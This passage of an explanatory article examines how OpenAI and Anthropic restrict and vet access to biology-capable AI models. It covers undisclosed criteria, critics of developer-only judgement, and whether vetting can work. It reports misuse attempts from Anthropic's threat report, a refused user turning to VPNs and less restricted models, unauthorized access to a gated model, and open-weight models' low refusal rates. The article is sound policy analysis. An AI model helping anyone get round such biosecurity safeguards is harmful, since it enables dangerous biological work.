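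Anthropic publicly acknowledged the gap in 2026, writing that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and promising to fix this through trusted access. A year after Anthropic first described its exemptions, most professional biologists still had no open route to its strongest model.

### Undisclosed criteria

Applicants also knew little about how the developers would judge them, though OpenAI disclosed somewhat more in 2026. In *Request access*, the form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, OpenAI says it evaluates applicants against stated principles, beginning with whether the organization does legitimate scientific research. It also says that the release is limited and that organizations it turns away may be eligible later.

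A laboratory can learn from these principles what OpenAI cares about, but not what evidence would satisfy it. A developer could fairly keep some checks private, because a full checklist would help an impostor prepare, but a rejected laboratory could still get a short explanation, as IBBIS's rejected applicants do.

OpenAI was also vague about why it restricted GPT-Rosalind at all. Yunyun Wang, who leads its life-science products, said the aim was to maximize use while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. TIME found it unclear why OpenAI had restricted this model. It noted that biological research takes many steps, so it is harder to tell whether a public release would have led to harm than it would be for a hacking tool.

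### Developers as sole judges

Some critics cared more about who applied the criteria than about the criteria themselves. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told TIME that companies don't get to decide how much toxic pollution goes into drinking water. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, believed developers were restricting models because they were genuinely worried, but he too thought the government needed to intervene.

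The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that Anthropic voluntarily blocked scientists' worrying requests and that no legal guardrails backed its decision. A competitor could have answered the same requests.

R&D World connected the problem to President Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone an executive order that would have set up government review of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense a little over a week later and, in the magazine's view, was "setting its own terms" for early government access.

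An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that working with trusted partners lets the company "make more capable systems available sooner to verified users." This is a reason for special access, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose the users. A better defence is that nobody else was choosing them, so a developer that waited for a public authority to vet scientists would have had to refuse all of them or trust everyone.

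Anthropic has since brought the US government into its decisions. This gives the company an outside check, but scientists abroad may not see that government as neutral.

### Can vetting work?

Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence that vetting is difficult. In September 2026 it described five cases in which scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous work. Besides the chikungunya proposal, these included studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals, experiments with orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and the automated design of toxic venom peptides (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

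A check of employment and qualifications could have confirmed that such people were scientists, but not what they intended. Anthropic couldn't determine their intentions even with access to their conversations, and it withheld their names partly because exposure might harm legitimate research. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon. The danger comes from specialized help in small steps, which a research plan on an application form may not reveal.

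Anthropic can reply that its monitoring found these cases, and that it banned some accounts and limited other suspicious ones to older models. But when the user who wanted help with chikungunya was refused, they used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to try less restricted models. TIME also reported that unauthorized users had apparently gained access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was reserving it for selected partners. That release was mainly for cybersecurity, but a biology program also depends on keeping outsiders out.

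No vetting process can solve the problem of open-weight models. The best of them refused fewer than half of the prompts that SecureBio thought a public model should decline. SecureBio estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead in capability, and TIME cited an Epoch AI estimate of three to seven months. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train models, according to Axios. If developers of open models followed such controls, their models would contain less dangerous knowledge but would also be somewhat less useful to the vaccine researchers who use them.

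The short lead also makes delays in granting access harmful. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that dangerous hacking capabilities will spread, so defenders need better tools earlier. The same reasoning applies to vaccine laboratories. OpenAI promised special access in June 2025 and first named customers for a restricted biology model ten months later. If Epoch AI's estimate holds for biology, open models had by then caught up with the first systems whose answers OpenAI restricted.
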